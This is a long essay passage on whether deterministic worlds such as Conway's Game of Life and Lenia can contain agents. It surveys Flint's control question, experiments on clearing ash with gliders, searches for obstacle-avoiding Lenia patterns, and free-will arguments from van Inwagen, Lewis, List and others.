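One can build something in a deterministic world and see how much of what agents do it can do, rather than argue over definitions. Dennett, quoted in Scientific American, thinks the Game of Life already shows that deterministic rules can generate structures capable of "action" and "control". Builders have made impressive machines in it, but mostly on empty grids, which is an important limitation.

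### A computer made of gliders

In the Game of Life, a stream of evenly spaced gliders can represent a string of bits, with a glider for each 1 and a gap for each 0. Builders also use glider guns, which emit gliders forever, and eaters, which absorb them. Two gliders that meet at a right angle with the right timing destroy each other, and this is enough to make logic gates:

- For NOT, send a gun's stream across the input. Each input glider destroys one of the gun's gliders, so a glider gets through exactly where the input has a gap.
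- For A AND B, send NOT B across A. A glider in A gets through only where NOT B has a gap, which is where B is 1. An eater absorbs what is left of NOT B.

Combinations of these gates can carry out any finite logical operation, and circulating gliders can store the results. With an unlimited grid, one can build a universal Turing machine, so the Game of Life can compute anything that an algorithm can, as Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* explains.

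For any computable policy, some arrangement of cells computes the policy's outputs from its inputs. Such an arrangement can pass several of the tests for agency. If it has one bit of memory, it acts in Biehl and Polani's sense, provided the ensemble includes both values of that bit in the same surroundings. If it runs a learning program, it could also pass Kenton and colleagues' test, which requires a system to change its policy when its actions have different effects.

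But a computer on an empty grid has nothing to sense or act on, and changing almost any of its live cells to dead will stop it working. A large machine can move only by rebuilding itself somewhere else. The Game of Life also has nothing like light, so a machine can find out what lies ahead only by sending something into it. The collision may change whatever was there and send stray gliders back. Even eaters work only when gliders hit them from certain directions, as *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* points out.

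Construction is much easier in empty space than in space that already contains something. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes how to encode construction instructions in the distances between a few gliders.

### Flint's control question

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, imagines a grid with 10³⁰ cells on each side. Someone chooses the value of every cell in a corner square with sides of 10²⁰ cells, which is one part in 10²⁰ of the total area, without seeing the other cells, which start with random values. Flint's "control question" is whether the person can fill the corner so that the whole grid looks like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

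No corner pattern can succeed in all possible surroundings. If the rest of the grid is empty except for a copy of the pattern in the opposite corner, rotated 180 degrees, the grid will always keep that symmetry, which a smiley face lacks. The opposite corner could also contain a pattern that makes a frowning face. Flint therefore requires success in only a fixed share of random surroundings, 99% in one version and 1% in another. The result only has to resemble the face, because an exact image might have no possible preceding state.

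Flint thinks this might be possible because our own laws of physics allow humans, who started in a small region and have gained influence over a much larger one. A computer in the Game of Life can compute anything a computer in our world can, so perhaps the corner could contain an AI that senses its surroundings, forms hypotheses about them and works toward the face. If the Game of Life allows agents that can extend their influence this way, the answer to the control question must be yes. Flint concludes that whether such agents are possible is a deep property of a world's laws.

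The argument has a gap, because being able to compute the same things does not guarantee being able to sense, move and survive. It also concerns an unusually powerful kind of agent, one that can rearrange its whole world, and a bacterium can be an agent without being able to do that.

Paul Christiano raises a further difficulty in the comments on Flint's essay. Our laws of physics seem to be reversible, which means that different states always lead to different later states. Under a reversible law, if 99% of the possible surroundings led to a smiley face, there would have to be at least as many smiley-face grids as there are surroundings in that 99%. But only a tiny fraction of grids look like a smiley face, which is far too few. An agent in a reversible world therefore needs favourable surroundings, such as mostly empty space. Humans had such surroundings, so their success is weak evidence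 of what an agent could do in random ones. The Game of Life is not reversible, because many different grids can lead to the same one, so this obstacle doesn't apply there.

Flint also proposes the "AI hypothesis", that any pattern able to control a region much larger than itself must do so through perception, cognition and action, as an AI would. Flint excludes exploding stars by requiring that such patterns be able to arrange matter into any simple shape.

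The commenter itaibn0 disagrees, arguing that random surroundings look much the same everywhere, so a method that clears them in one place should work across the whole grid. Inventing the method might take great intelligence, but the inventor could then build it into the corner as a fixed routine. Flint replies that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet rearranging the cosmos seems to require something like an AI. itaibn0 answers that our universe is even only at the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains things as different as planets and raindrops, and intelligence is useful for dealing with that variety.

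I find itaibn0's objection convincing for the Game of Life. A pattern that made the face in 99% of random surroundings would be easy to describe as having a goal, because someone who knew the goal could usually predict the final grid without knowing the surroundings. But the pattern could still fail Kenton and colleagues' test if it followed a fixed routine.

### Clearing the debris

A random grid soon settles into what builders call ash, a scattering of small patterns that stay still or repeat. Rival agents are unlikely to form in it. Oscar Cunningham's rule of thumb, given in the comments on Flint's essay, is that a random field of A cells should contain any particular pattern of up to about log₂ A cells. For Flint's grid of 10⁶⁰ cells, the limit is about 199 cells, or roughly a 14-by-14 square, which is almost certainly too small for an intelligent machine.

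The main problem is therefore clearing the ash. In *Life inside the game of life*, a forum thread that ran into 2015, the builder itaibn describes repeatedly firing gliders from one spot into a strip of ash. One glider every 200 or 1,000 steps seemed to clear a path, but one every 30 or 100 steps did not. Some runs cleared 10,000 cells. At one glider every 200 steps, about 20 gliders were needed to lengthen the path by one cell diagonally.

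At that rate, a path across Flint's grid would take about 4 × 10³³ steps, far fewer than the 10⁶⁰ available. Width and reliability are bigger problems than speed. The path was only wide enough for a single stream of gliders, and a method that seemed to widen it failed in further tests. Some pieces of ash also act as eaters and block the stream. itaibn warned that the results varied widely and that the experiments included no statistical tests. Cunningham later tried firing gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, but this produced a "stalagmite of ash". Another commenter recognised this result from a similar experiment with glider guns.

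Another builder in the same thread points out that the method doesn't have to work every time, because a self-copying machine only has to fail less than half the time for its numbers to grow on average. The builder suggests testing each cell of a site with a small disturbance that sends a glider back if the cell is empty. If the glider doesn't return on time, the machine goes back to clearing. Such a machine would perceive its surroundings in Biehl and Polani's sense, since the returning glider affects what it does next, whereas a gun that fires at a fixed rate would not perceive anything unless something hit it.

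After further experiments in October 2021, Dave Greene commented on Flint's essay that a clearing mechanism looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. The mechanism was still unproven, but Greene thought it might let a very slow face-building machine succeed more than 99% of the time. In mid-2026, builders were still looking for groups of spaceships that clear ash, according to *Construction Challenges and Ideas*. One search found a reaction in which a block, a very common piece of ash, absorbs two spaceships.

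### A region of the grid as an agent

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, consider grid worlds that can run any computation and that update every cell by the same local rule. They show when we can treat part of the grid as an agent and the rest as its environment. Their example is the Game of Life, although they don't suggest programming an agent in it.

An embedded automaton, in their definition, has three sets of cells: X for its input, Θ for its internal state and Y for its output. Two functions describe how it works:

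y = π(x, θ) and θ′ = u(x, θ).

The first gives the output for the present input and internal state, and the second gives the next internal state.

Their theorem uses the boundary of Θ for k steps, which is the set of outside cells that, together with Θ, determine the values in Θ k steps later. A single cell in the Game of Life has a boundary of 8 cells for one step and 24 for two. If X is exactly the boundary of Θ for some k, the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory, acting in a partially observable environment. Cells beyond the boundary can affect the automaton only by changing its later inputs, so they act as the environment's hidden state. Unlike Biehl and Virgo's definition, this equivalence doesn't require the policy to be optimal for any goal.

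The theorem lets us define a perception-action loop inside a cellular automaton, but it doesn't distinguish agents from anything else there. We could take any ten-by-ten square and treat the 44 cells around it as its input and its own outermost cells as its output. The condition seems to hold even if the square contains only ash. The chosen cells also stay in one place, so a moving pattern such as a glider would soon leave them.

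Biehl and Polani's tests don't exclude such cases either. Even a single cell perceives its neighbours, and if all starting states are equally likely, it also acts whenever exactly two of them are alive, so H(M′|E) is about 0.11 bits at the first step.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that the size of Θ limits what an automaton can do. With n two-valued cells it has at most 2ⁿ internal states, so under a constant input it must start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps. Ten cells, for example, cannot count more than 1,024 steps. No automaton, however large, can produce every sequence of inputs and outputs. The Game of Life can run any computable policy only if the policy has enough space, and a policy that remembers every input keeps needing more space.

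They propose measuring an automaton's ability to keep adapting by its "interactivity":

I = K(future) − K(future | past).

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the automaton's future inputs and outputs, either from nothing or from a record of the past ones. Interactivity is high when the future behaviour is complex but much easier to describe given the past. Unlike the entropies in Biehl and Polani's tests, interactivity doesn't require an ensemble, so a judge could in principle apply it to a single deterministic history.

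No algorithm can calculate K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues estimate interactivity from prediction errors. High interactivity doesn't guarantee adaptation. A device that stores a long random string and keeps repeating it would score highly, because its next output is hard to describe without its past outputs but easy to copy from them. The researchers call the link between interactivity and adaptation a speculative thesis.

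### Searching for robust patterns in Lenia

In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for patterns that can survive contact with obstacles. They searched in Lenia, a family of cellular automata whose cells take any value from 0 to 1. At each step, the rule combines the values around a cell, converts the result into an amount of growth or decay, and adds that amount to the cell's value.

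The researchers looked for a pattern that forms its own body, maintains itself and behaves effectively in its environment. They designed the obstacles and the rule by which obstacles destroy nearby matter. They used a search to set the law's other 132 parameters and a starting pattern of 40 by 40 cells. This method could therefore show that some deterministic laws allow such patterns, but not that a law chosen in advance would.

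Each search began with 40 random sets of parameters and then repeated these steps 120 times:

1. Choose a target position, usually a little further away than earlier patterns had reached.
2. Start from the recorded parameters that had come closest to it.
3. Adjust them by gradient descent, a method of making small changes that reduce an error, so that after 50 steps the pattern looks more like a disk at the target. In four out of five rounds, random changes came first.
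4. Test the result with 20 random arrangements of obstacles, and record the position reached.

Only the right half of the grid contained obstacles, so each search first had to find patterns that could move and then patterns that could get past obstacles. The researchers ran ten searches and compared them with random searches that used the same number of simulations.

| | Guided search | Random search |
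|---|---|---|
| Simulations in total | about 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Those that also passed the obstacle test | 261 | 20 |

A pattern passed the obstacle test if it survived at least 95% of the obstacle arrangements. Nine of the ten guided searches found at least one pattern that passed. With the same number of simulations, guided search found about 13 times as many passing patterns as random search, mostly because it found more patterns that moved at all. Of the moving patterns, 54% passed in the guided searches and 67% in the random ones, although the guided searches also produced faster patterns.

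The best ten patterns also did well in conditions that the search had not included. They nearly always survived grids with up to 48 obstacles, and they kept working when cells updated at irregular times. Fast-moving obstacles and strong noise could destroy them. These survival rates cannot be compared with Beer's figures for gliders, because Beer tried every possible arrangement of the neighbouring cells, while Hamon and colleagues tested a selection of obstacles.

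To see how the patterns avoid obstacles, the researchers removed part of a pattern by hand, with no obstacle nearby. The pattern rebuilt its shape and changed direction. An obstacle has the same effect when it damages the pattern's edge. The pattern therefore detects obstacles by something like touch, and repairing the damage makes it turn.

These patterns have a better claim to agency than a glider. They perceive obstacles in Biehl and Polani's sense, because an obstacle changes what they do next. They probably also act, if the ensemble includes slightly different patterns in the same cells and surroundings. They meet Barandiaran and colleagues' individuality condition fairly well, and they can fail at something their survival depends on, because a collision can destroy them.

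The case that these patterns have goals is weaker. The targets belonged to the search, and the finished pattern contains no record of them. Turning after a collision also resembles the behavior of the wall-following triangle, which was classified as a device under Orseau and colleagues' method. There is also no sign that a pattern would learn to respond differently if turning started to lead it into obstacles. A new search under those conditions might find a pattern that responds differently, so under Kenton and colleagues' test it would be more natural to count the search as part of the agent, as with the thermostat and its designers.

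## Whether the alternatives are real

A Lenia pattern that turns right after hitting an obstacle probably counts as acting under Biehl and Polani's definition, but the alternative that makes the turn an action occurs in another trajectory. In the actual trajectory, the law and the starting state allow only the right turn. Someone could therefore accept every result about the ensemble of trajectories and still say that this pattern could not have done anything else here. The objection applies whether the judge found the other trajectory by varying the starting state, intervening or stipulating options.

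Philosophers have long debated the same objection as it applies to people.

### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the objection its best-known form in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets out a version that uses an operator N. N(p) means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true. Van Inwagen adopts two rules for it:

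- Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then N(p).
- Beta: if N(p) and N(if p, then q), then N(q).

For example, if no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and no one has a choice about whether all life ends if it does, then by Beta no one has a choice about whether all life ends.

Let H describe the state of the whole world at some time before there were any agents, let L be the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, such as that someone raised a hand this morning. The argument assumes determinism and continues as follows:

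1. Necessarily, if H and L, then P. (This is what determinism means.)
2. Necessarily, if H, then (if L, then P). (This restates line 1.)
3. N(if H, then (if L, then P)). (By Alpha.)
4. N(H). (No one has a choice about the distant past.)
5. N(if L, then P). (By Beta, from lines 3 and 4.)
6. N(L). (No one has a choice about the laws.)
7. N(P). (By Beta, from lines 5 and 6.)

So no one ever had a choice about whether that hand went up. The argument is easy to apply to a toy universe. If a glider is already on the grid at the first step, H has to describe it too, but the glider did not choose to be there.

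### What "could" might mean

A traditional reply is that "she could have raised her hand" means "if she had tried to raise her hand, she would have". On this reading, the argument fails at Beta. Lines 4 and 6 are true, because nobody who tried to change the past or the laws would succeed. But someone who left a hand down might well have raised it if they had tried, and determinism doesn't rule that out.

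The standard counterexample to the conditional reading is a person who cannot try to do otherwise. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List 2011, published in final form in 2014) describes an agent whose obsession makes it psychologically impossible to attempt any action but one. The agent might succeed if it tried something else, so on the conditional reading it could do otherwise, but most people would say that it couldn't.

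The two-bit system has a similar problem when it is at rest at (0, 0). "If M were 1, the system would start cycling" is true, but the law never makes M equal to 1 from that state.

Beta is itself invalid, as the philosophers McKay and Johnson showed in 1996 and van Inwagen accepted. Suppose nobody tosses a certain fair coin, although somebody could have. The coin does not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. Yet somebody did have a choice about whether both statements were true, since a toss would have made one of them false. Beta implies that nobody had that choice.

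The argument survives the coin-toss counterexample if N(p) is redefined. Van Inwagen changed it to mean that p is true and no one could ever do anything such that, if they did it, p *might* be false. Tossing the coin might make it land heads, so the counterexample no longer works. *How to Make Beta Better* argues that the revised argument is logically valid on a suitable interpretation. Another repair treats the past (H) and the laws (L) together. If no one has a choice about whether H and L are both true, and P necessarily follows from them, then no one has a choice about P.

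### Lewis on breaking the laws

The philosopher David Lewis questioned what the argument assumes about ability. Suppose that determinism is true and that Lewis kept a hand down during a vote but was able to raise it. If the hand had gone up, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. Lewis may then seem to have been able to change one or the other, which is absurd.

Lewis replied that this confuses two claims:

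- Lewis was able to do something such that, if he had done it, the laws (or the past) would have been different.
- Lewis was able to do something that would have *caused* the laws (or the past) to be different.

Only the second is absurd, and someone who believes in free will under determinism needs only the first. On Lewis's theory of such "if" statements, the past would have been the same until shortly before the decision, and the laws would have been slightly different, just enough to let events take another course from there. Other philosophers keep the laws fixed, so for them the past would have been different all the way back to the Big Bang.

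Both options are available in a cellular automaton. An intervention keeps the past but breaks the law at one point, much as in Lewis's theory. Varying the starting state keeps the law but changes the past back to the first step, as with the swapped fish.

Lewis's distinction is sound, but it defends the claim that people have ordinary abilities against only one charge of absurdity. It gives no reason to believe that M or a glider has such abilities, and it may not even rule out incredible abilities. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against van Inwagen but argues that Lewis's view of laws can't rule out an ability to perform miracles. Beebee's remedy is a broadly conditional account of ability, which van Inwagen's side tends to reject.

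The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the attempt to derive an absurdity fails, but that the opposing intuition remains. This is the intuition that we can do only what is consistent with the actual past and the laws of nature. Anyone who understands ability this way will conclude that nobody in a deterministic world can ever do otherwise.

### Alternatives at a coarser level

List accepts that free will requires more than one possible action, and doesn't reduce this requirement to a conditional. Determinism says that only one future is *physically* possible. To conclude that only one action is possible *for the agent*, we need a further assumption linking the two, which List thinks is false.

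List's reason is that theories of agents describe the world coarsely. A psychologist might describe someone as hungry and standing in front of a menu, and an enormous number of particle arrangements fit that description. List uses a function σ to assign a coarse "agential" state to each physical state, so the physical state determines the agential one, but many physical states can share the same agential state. An action is agentially possible at time t if the agent goes on to perform it in at least one physically possible history that has the same agential states as the actual history up to t.

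In List's illustration, several physical histories run side by side for five steps and never branch. At the first step, the three states on the left count as one agential state and the three on the right as another. Histories that start in the same group later move into different groups, so at the agential level they look like a branching tree.

In Biehl and Polani's test, the environment is exactly the same in both histories, and a different entity takes the alternative action. In List's test, the agent's state is the same in both histories as far as psychology can describe it, and the hidden differences may be in the agent, its surroundings or both.

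List offers two further reasons to take the coarse level seriously. The first comes from how people use the word "can". Following the linguist Angelika Kratzer, List holds that "can" always means "can, in view of certain facts", and the context determines which facts. Someone who says that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar normally means that this was possible in view of Brutus's capacities as an agent, not in view of the full physical history of the world.

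The other reason comes from science. Decision theory and game theory model agents as having sets of options, and adding or removing an option can change what the theory predicts, even if nobody would choose that option. List therefore thinks that options are indispensable to our best theories of agents, and that we should accept what our best theories require.

### M on its own

The two-bit system, in which M′ = M XOR E and E′ = M, shows how List's definition works. Let the coarse description record only M. There are four possible starting states:

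| Starting state (M, E) | Values of M over time |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, … |
| (1, 0) | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … |
| (1, 1) | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, … |

Whatever value M has at the start, two histories fit it, and M's next value is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so two continuations are agentially possible. After two values of M, only one continuation is possible, because no two histories begin with the same two values. E always holds M's previous value, so the coarse record now contains both bits, and each later value of M is the XOR of the two values before it.

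If all four starting states are equally likely, someone who sees only the present value of M and keeps no record could never be sure of the next value. List's definition is stricter because it requires the whole coarse past to be the same. By that standard, M can do otherwise only at the first step.

List would probably welcome this verdict. He says that if psychology turned out to be deterministic, so that an agent's psychological past allowed only one action, there would be no free will in the relevant sense. M is in that position after its first step.

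### A system that stays open

The doubling map behaves very differently. Its state is a number x that is at least 0 and less than 1. Each step doubles x and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. This law, x′ = 2x mod 1, is deterministic. Suppose the coarse description records only the first digit of x after the binary point, which is 0 if x is below one half and 1 otherwise.

Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, and subtracting 1 removes any 1 that has crossed the binary point. So the coarse record lists the digits of the starting number, one per step. For example, the records for 0.3 and 0.31 both begin with 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, but the next entry is 0 for 0.3 and 1 for 0.31.

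However long the record is, some starting numbers consistent with it give 0 as the next digit and others give 1. If every starting number is equally likely, each new digit is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, even given all the earlier ones. The coarse level therefore always has more than one possible next digit even though the detailed level is deterministic, as List's argument requires.

Hardly anyone would call the doubling map an agent, so alternatives of this kind are not enough for agency. List considers a related worry, that an action the agent's state leaves open is only a fluke, and responds by separating what is possible for an agent from what is rational for it. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "here I stand; I can do no other". According to List, Luther could have recanted, but standing firm was the only option that fitted his beliefs and values. The doubling map has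 no beliefs or values that could favour one digit over the other, or at least none that anyone needs to describe it. An account of agency based on List's alternatives would therefore still need an account of goals.

### How much can stay open

The doubling map can stay open forever only because its starting number has infinitely many digits. A finite system has a fixed supply of alternatives. Suppose that a deterministic system has N possible states, and let C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on be its coarse states over time. The starting state determines all of them, so their joint entropy cannot exceed the entropy of the starting state, which is at most log₂ N. We can divide the joint entropy into what each step adds:

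H(C₀) + H(C₁|C₀) + H(C₂|C₀, C₁) + … ≤ log₂ N.

No term is negative and their sum is bounded, so over a long run nearly all of them must be close to zero. If all N starting states are equally likely, the bound also holds for each history separately, because every coarse history that can occur has a probability of at least 1/N, so observing all of it reveals at most log₂ N bits.

The two-bit system has four states, so its limit is 2 bits. M uses one bit for its first value and the other for its second.

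The limit applies to the total information revealed, not to the number of times the next step can be open. Suppose an alarm counts down from an unknown number between 0 and 1,023, and the coarse description records only whether it has rung. The alarm has 1,024 possible states, so it can reveal at most 10 bits. Yet it can remain open for more than a thousand steps whether the alarm will have rung by the next one, because each silent step rules out only one starting number. If an agent with the same number of possible states faced evenly balanced choices, it would run out of them after ten, because each choice would rule out half of the remaining states.

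A seven-by-seven grid in the Game of Life holds 49 bits, enough for at most 49 evenly balanced choices between two options. Someone who made one such choice every second for eighty years would need about 2.5 billion bits, which a grid of 50,000 by 50,000 cells could hold. The limit therefore matters for toy systems but probably not for anything the size of a person. It also shows that all the alternatives left open at the coarse level come from details of the starting state that the coarse description omits.

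### Whether openness is only ignorance

The alternatives may seem to be just gaps in someone's knowledge, because anyone who knew the starting number of the doubling map exactly could write down all its digits in advance. List expects critics to complain that free will has been "defined into existence" relative to details that psychology does not capture.

List replies that beliefs and desires don't appear in physics either, and few people doubt that they are real. Psychologists leave out the positions of atoms because the coarser description explains human behaviour better, not merely because they have failed to measure them. If that is a good reason to accept that beliefs are real, List sees no reason to treat options differently. In a later overview, *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List describes free will as an emergent higher-level phenomenon and argues that it is real because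 it is similarly indispensable to explaining human behaviour.

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, argues that List's definition of possible action assumes what List needs to prove. List says that an action is possible for an agent if it is consistent with the *agential* past, but van Inwagen's side holds that the physical past also limits what agents can do. Birch proposes a bridging principle that a combined physical and agential history is open to an agent only if its physical part is physically possible, given the physical past. Van Inwagen's argument then works again if we add this principle and the premise that no agent can change how physical states determine agential ones.

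Suppose the two-bit system starts at (1, 1). List's definition allows M's next value to be 0 or 1, but Birch's principle allows only 0, because M would stay at 1 only if E had started at 0.

List can reject the principle by arguing that "can" belongs to the agential level and has no meaning when applied to physical details. Birch replies that people do mix the levels. "I cannot stop a virus mutating" makes sense, even though a mutation is a physical event. Birch accepts that rejecting the principle is a possible response, but suspects that many people who think free will is compatible with determinism would not want to reject it, because they agree that nobody can do what is physically impossible.

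Other critics try to connect the levels differently. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, constructs a probabilistic model from assumptions List reportedly accepts, and concludes that physical determinism makes it impossible for agents to do otherwise. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an example called the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical details can matter to what an agent is able to do. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, agrees with List that the meaning of "possible" depends on context and that this helps reconcile free will with determinism, but calls List's agent-level version of this view questionable.

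Neither side can settle the dispute by defining its terms. List's best argument appeals to successful sciences, and it is much stronger for people than for gliders. Psychology gives a reason to describe people in terms of options, but the two-bit system has no comparable science, so only the judge's choice makes M the right coarse description. If the judge also records E, every alternative disappears. In toy universes, List's alternatives are therefore as frame-dependent as Abel and colleagues take agency in general to be. A judge could reduce this dependence by showing that some coarse description of a cellular automaton predicts much better than its rivals, but this would not answer someone who believes the physical past limits what agents can do.

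### Being the source of an action

Some philosophers avoid the dispute by dropping the requirement that an agent have alternatives. They hold that the agent need only be the source of the action. Luther's remark that he could do no other, taken literally, fits this view, since a person without alternatives may still take full responsibility.

In a deterministic system, it is hard to say why the source of an action should be the agent and not the starting state. Krumm and Müller (2023), in *Free Agency and Determinism*, look for an answer in the theory of computation. Stephen Wolfram and Seth Lloyd had earlier looked for one in the difficulty of prediction. Wolfram suggested that human behaviour is computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what a person will do without working through every step. Lloyd argued that any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes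 take longer than the decisions themselves. Otherwise, one could build a decider that uses the method to predict its own answer and then gives the opposite one.

Krumm and Müller think that such results explain why people seem free, but not whether they are free. They imagine a cook, John, who sometimes makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup in memory of his late wife. One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment in perfect detail and lock the data in a safe with a computer, which calculates what he will make for breakfast. The computer may not finish until after breakfast, but its answer depends only on the data from the evening before. The scientists could then tell John that his thoughts and feelings that morning had no effect on the decision.

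The computer's speed seems irrelevant to whether they are right. Krumm and Müller ask whether the calculation had to contain something that corresponds to John's thoughts about his wife. If the computer could get the right answer by completely unrelated means, John has reason to worry. But if every successful calculation must include a near copy of those thoughts, and if we identify John with the pattern of his thoughts rather than with particular matter, the computer got the answer only by running John again. A process is the *computational source* of its behaviour if reproducing that behaviour typically requires an almost exact, step-by-step simulation of everything relevant in the process, however much time is available.

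By this standard, a glider on an empty grid is not the source of its path, because one can work out its position without simulating every step. After four million steps, it will be a million cells down and a million to the right of where it started. A computer made of gliders might be the source of its outputs if its program allows no such shortcut.

Krumm and Müller conjecture that a large class of processes have this property, but they did not find a complete definition of it. They work with Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. To say that a predictor contains a copy of a process, we need a function that translates the predictor's states into the states of the process. If we allow any function, the condition rules nothing out, because the predictor has to start with a description of the process and its input, and the function could use that description to do the whole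 simulation. Even a predictor that worked quite differently would then appear to contain a copy.

Krumm and Müller find that limiting the allowed functions to simple or fast ones matters less than requiring them to preserve how each state of the process leads to the next. They connect this requirement to the search for a suitable simulation preorder, a way of ranking Turing machines by which others they can simulate. They identify specific obstacles to a definition and leave the main question open.

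Even a good definition would not distinguish agents from other processes. If the property is as common as Krumm and Müller expect, many processes that nobody calls agents will have it. The definition also doesn't say where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. Someone who wants to predict what John eats for breakfast must simulate the contents of his fridge as well as his thoughts, so the fridge may be part of the source of what he eats.

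Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, raises a different objection, that unavoidable simulation isn't enough to make an agent the source of an act if a complete earlier mechanism already fixes the act. This is true if being a source means being a first cause, but then nothing inside a deterministic system is a source, except perhaps its starting state. Krumm and Müller's weaker sense of "source" at least answers the scientists in the story. John's state in the evening did settle what he would have for breakfast, but only by leading to the thoughts that settled it in the morning.

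### Whether autonomy requires undecidability

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the much stronger claim that for every truly autonomous system, some questions about its future are undecidable. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

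Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it meets three conditions. Immediate inputs alone do not determine its internal state, its actions come partly from its own internal logic, and it can both read from its environment and write to it. The argument then has two steps:

1. An autonomous agent that can achieve arbitrary goals can imitate any Turing machine, using its environment as the machine's memory tape.
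2. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine will halt, so no algorithm can decide in general whether such an agent will ever reach certain states.

The two-bit system appears to be a counterexample. M's next value depends on both M and E, so M contributes to what it does next, and E in turn copies M. But the system has only four states, and running it for a few steps shows which of them it will ever reach. Every finite deterministic system is decidable in this way, because one can run it until a state repeats.

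The proof therefore depends mainly on the words "arbitrary goals", which are not part of the definition of autonomy and which Azadi leaves out when stating the main theorem in words. Achieving arbitrary goals is also a very demanding requirement, which a bacterium cannot meet. Even with this requirement, the proof shows only that one could design an autonomous agent to imitate a Turing machine, not that every autonomous agent has enough internal states, or the right rules, to do so.

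A small controller with finitely many states becomes a universal computer if its environment supplies an unlimited tape, but the undecidable questions are then about the controller and environment together. The Game of Life on an infinite grid also has undecidable questions, whether or not it contains agents.

Azadi also argues that a computationally irreducible system generates new information as it runs, even if its law is deterministic. Azadi measures this information by the length of the shortest program that produces the system's history from its starting state, and says that this length grows in proportion to time. But it grows at most logarithmically, because a program that contains the law needs only the number of steps, t, which takes about log₂ t bits to write down. For a million steps, that is about 20 bits in addition to the length of the law. This agrees with the log₂ N limit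 on coarse histories, since in both cases the starting state already contains the information. An irreducible process may take a long time to reveal that information, but the time it takes doesn't measure how much information there is. Azadi also confuses the two when defining irreducibility, by requiring a program's length to keep pace with its running time.

### Laws at a higher level

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, argue for more than coarse alternatives. They claim that a physical system can contain a higher level with its own laws, and that this level can change what happens at the lower level without violating any law of physics.

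They start with a helpful result about why an ordinary coarse description can't do this. Let x be the detailed state of the system's base, v whatever else affects it, and X = b(x) a coarse description of x. Suppose that the next detailed state seems to depend on X:

x′ = p(x, v, X).

Since the coarse variable X equals b(x), we can substitute b(x) for X and get a law that contains only x and v. X is then unnecessary, and Ohmura and colleagues conclude that it has no causal power of its own. List's agential states are coarse descriptions of this kind. List could reply that these states are still indispensable for explanation, but Ohmura and colleagues are looking for a mechanism.

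Their solution is to add a sequence of symbols, c, that the detailed state x does not determine. The sequence specifies an equation for the system to satisfy. For example, if X and Y are two neural networks, c might require that applying X and then Y give the same result as applying Y and then X. The system measures how far it is from satisfying the equation and adjusts the networks' connections to reduce the error. Meanwhile, c changes according to a separate law:

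x′ = p(x, v, error), c′ = P(c, w),

where the error depends on both c and x, and w stands for other variables outside the base. When c changes, the system has a new equation to satisfy and begins to adjust itself again. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law P with the "I" that initiates actions. They conclude that laws at the lower level alone do not determine what the system does.

This conclusion depends on leaving c out of the lower level. A physical system has to store the sequence in something, such as magnets, molecules or the cells of an automaton. If we include c and w in the state, we can combine the two laws into one that determines the complete next state from the present one. The law for x alone is incomplete only because x is not the whole system. Ohmura and colleagues accept that physical causes are sufficient for every physical event, so they can't object to including the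 symbols. Their model therefore doesn't give a deterministic system any freedom from its law.

A simpler example is a heating timer that lowers the target temperature from 20 degrees to 16 every night, regardless of the room's temperature. Someone who knew only the room's temperature and the state of the heater could not predict the change and might say that the timer followed a law of its own, but the timer is as physical and predictable as the heater.

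The timer does have a one-way influence on the heater, because it sets the heater's goal and the heater sets nothing for the timer. Ohmura and colleagues see such asymmetry as a mark of agents. It resembles Barandiaran and colleagues' idea that an agent can change the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. A judge could look for this asymmetry in a cellular automaton by intervening on the cells that store c and then on the rest. But one-way influence is easy to find. If a third bit N is added to the two-bit system and copies E, then E influences N and N influences nothing, but this does not make E an agent.
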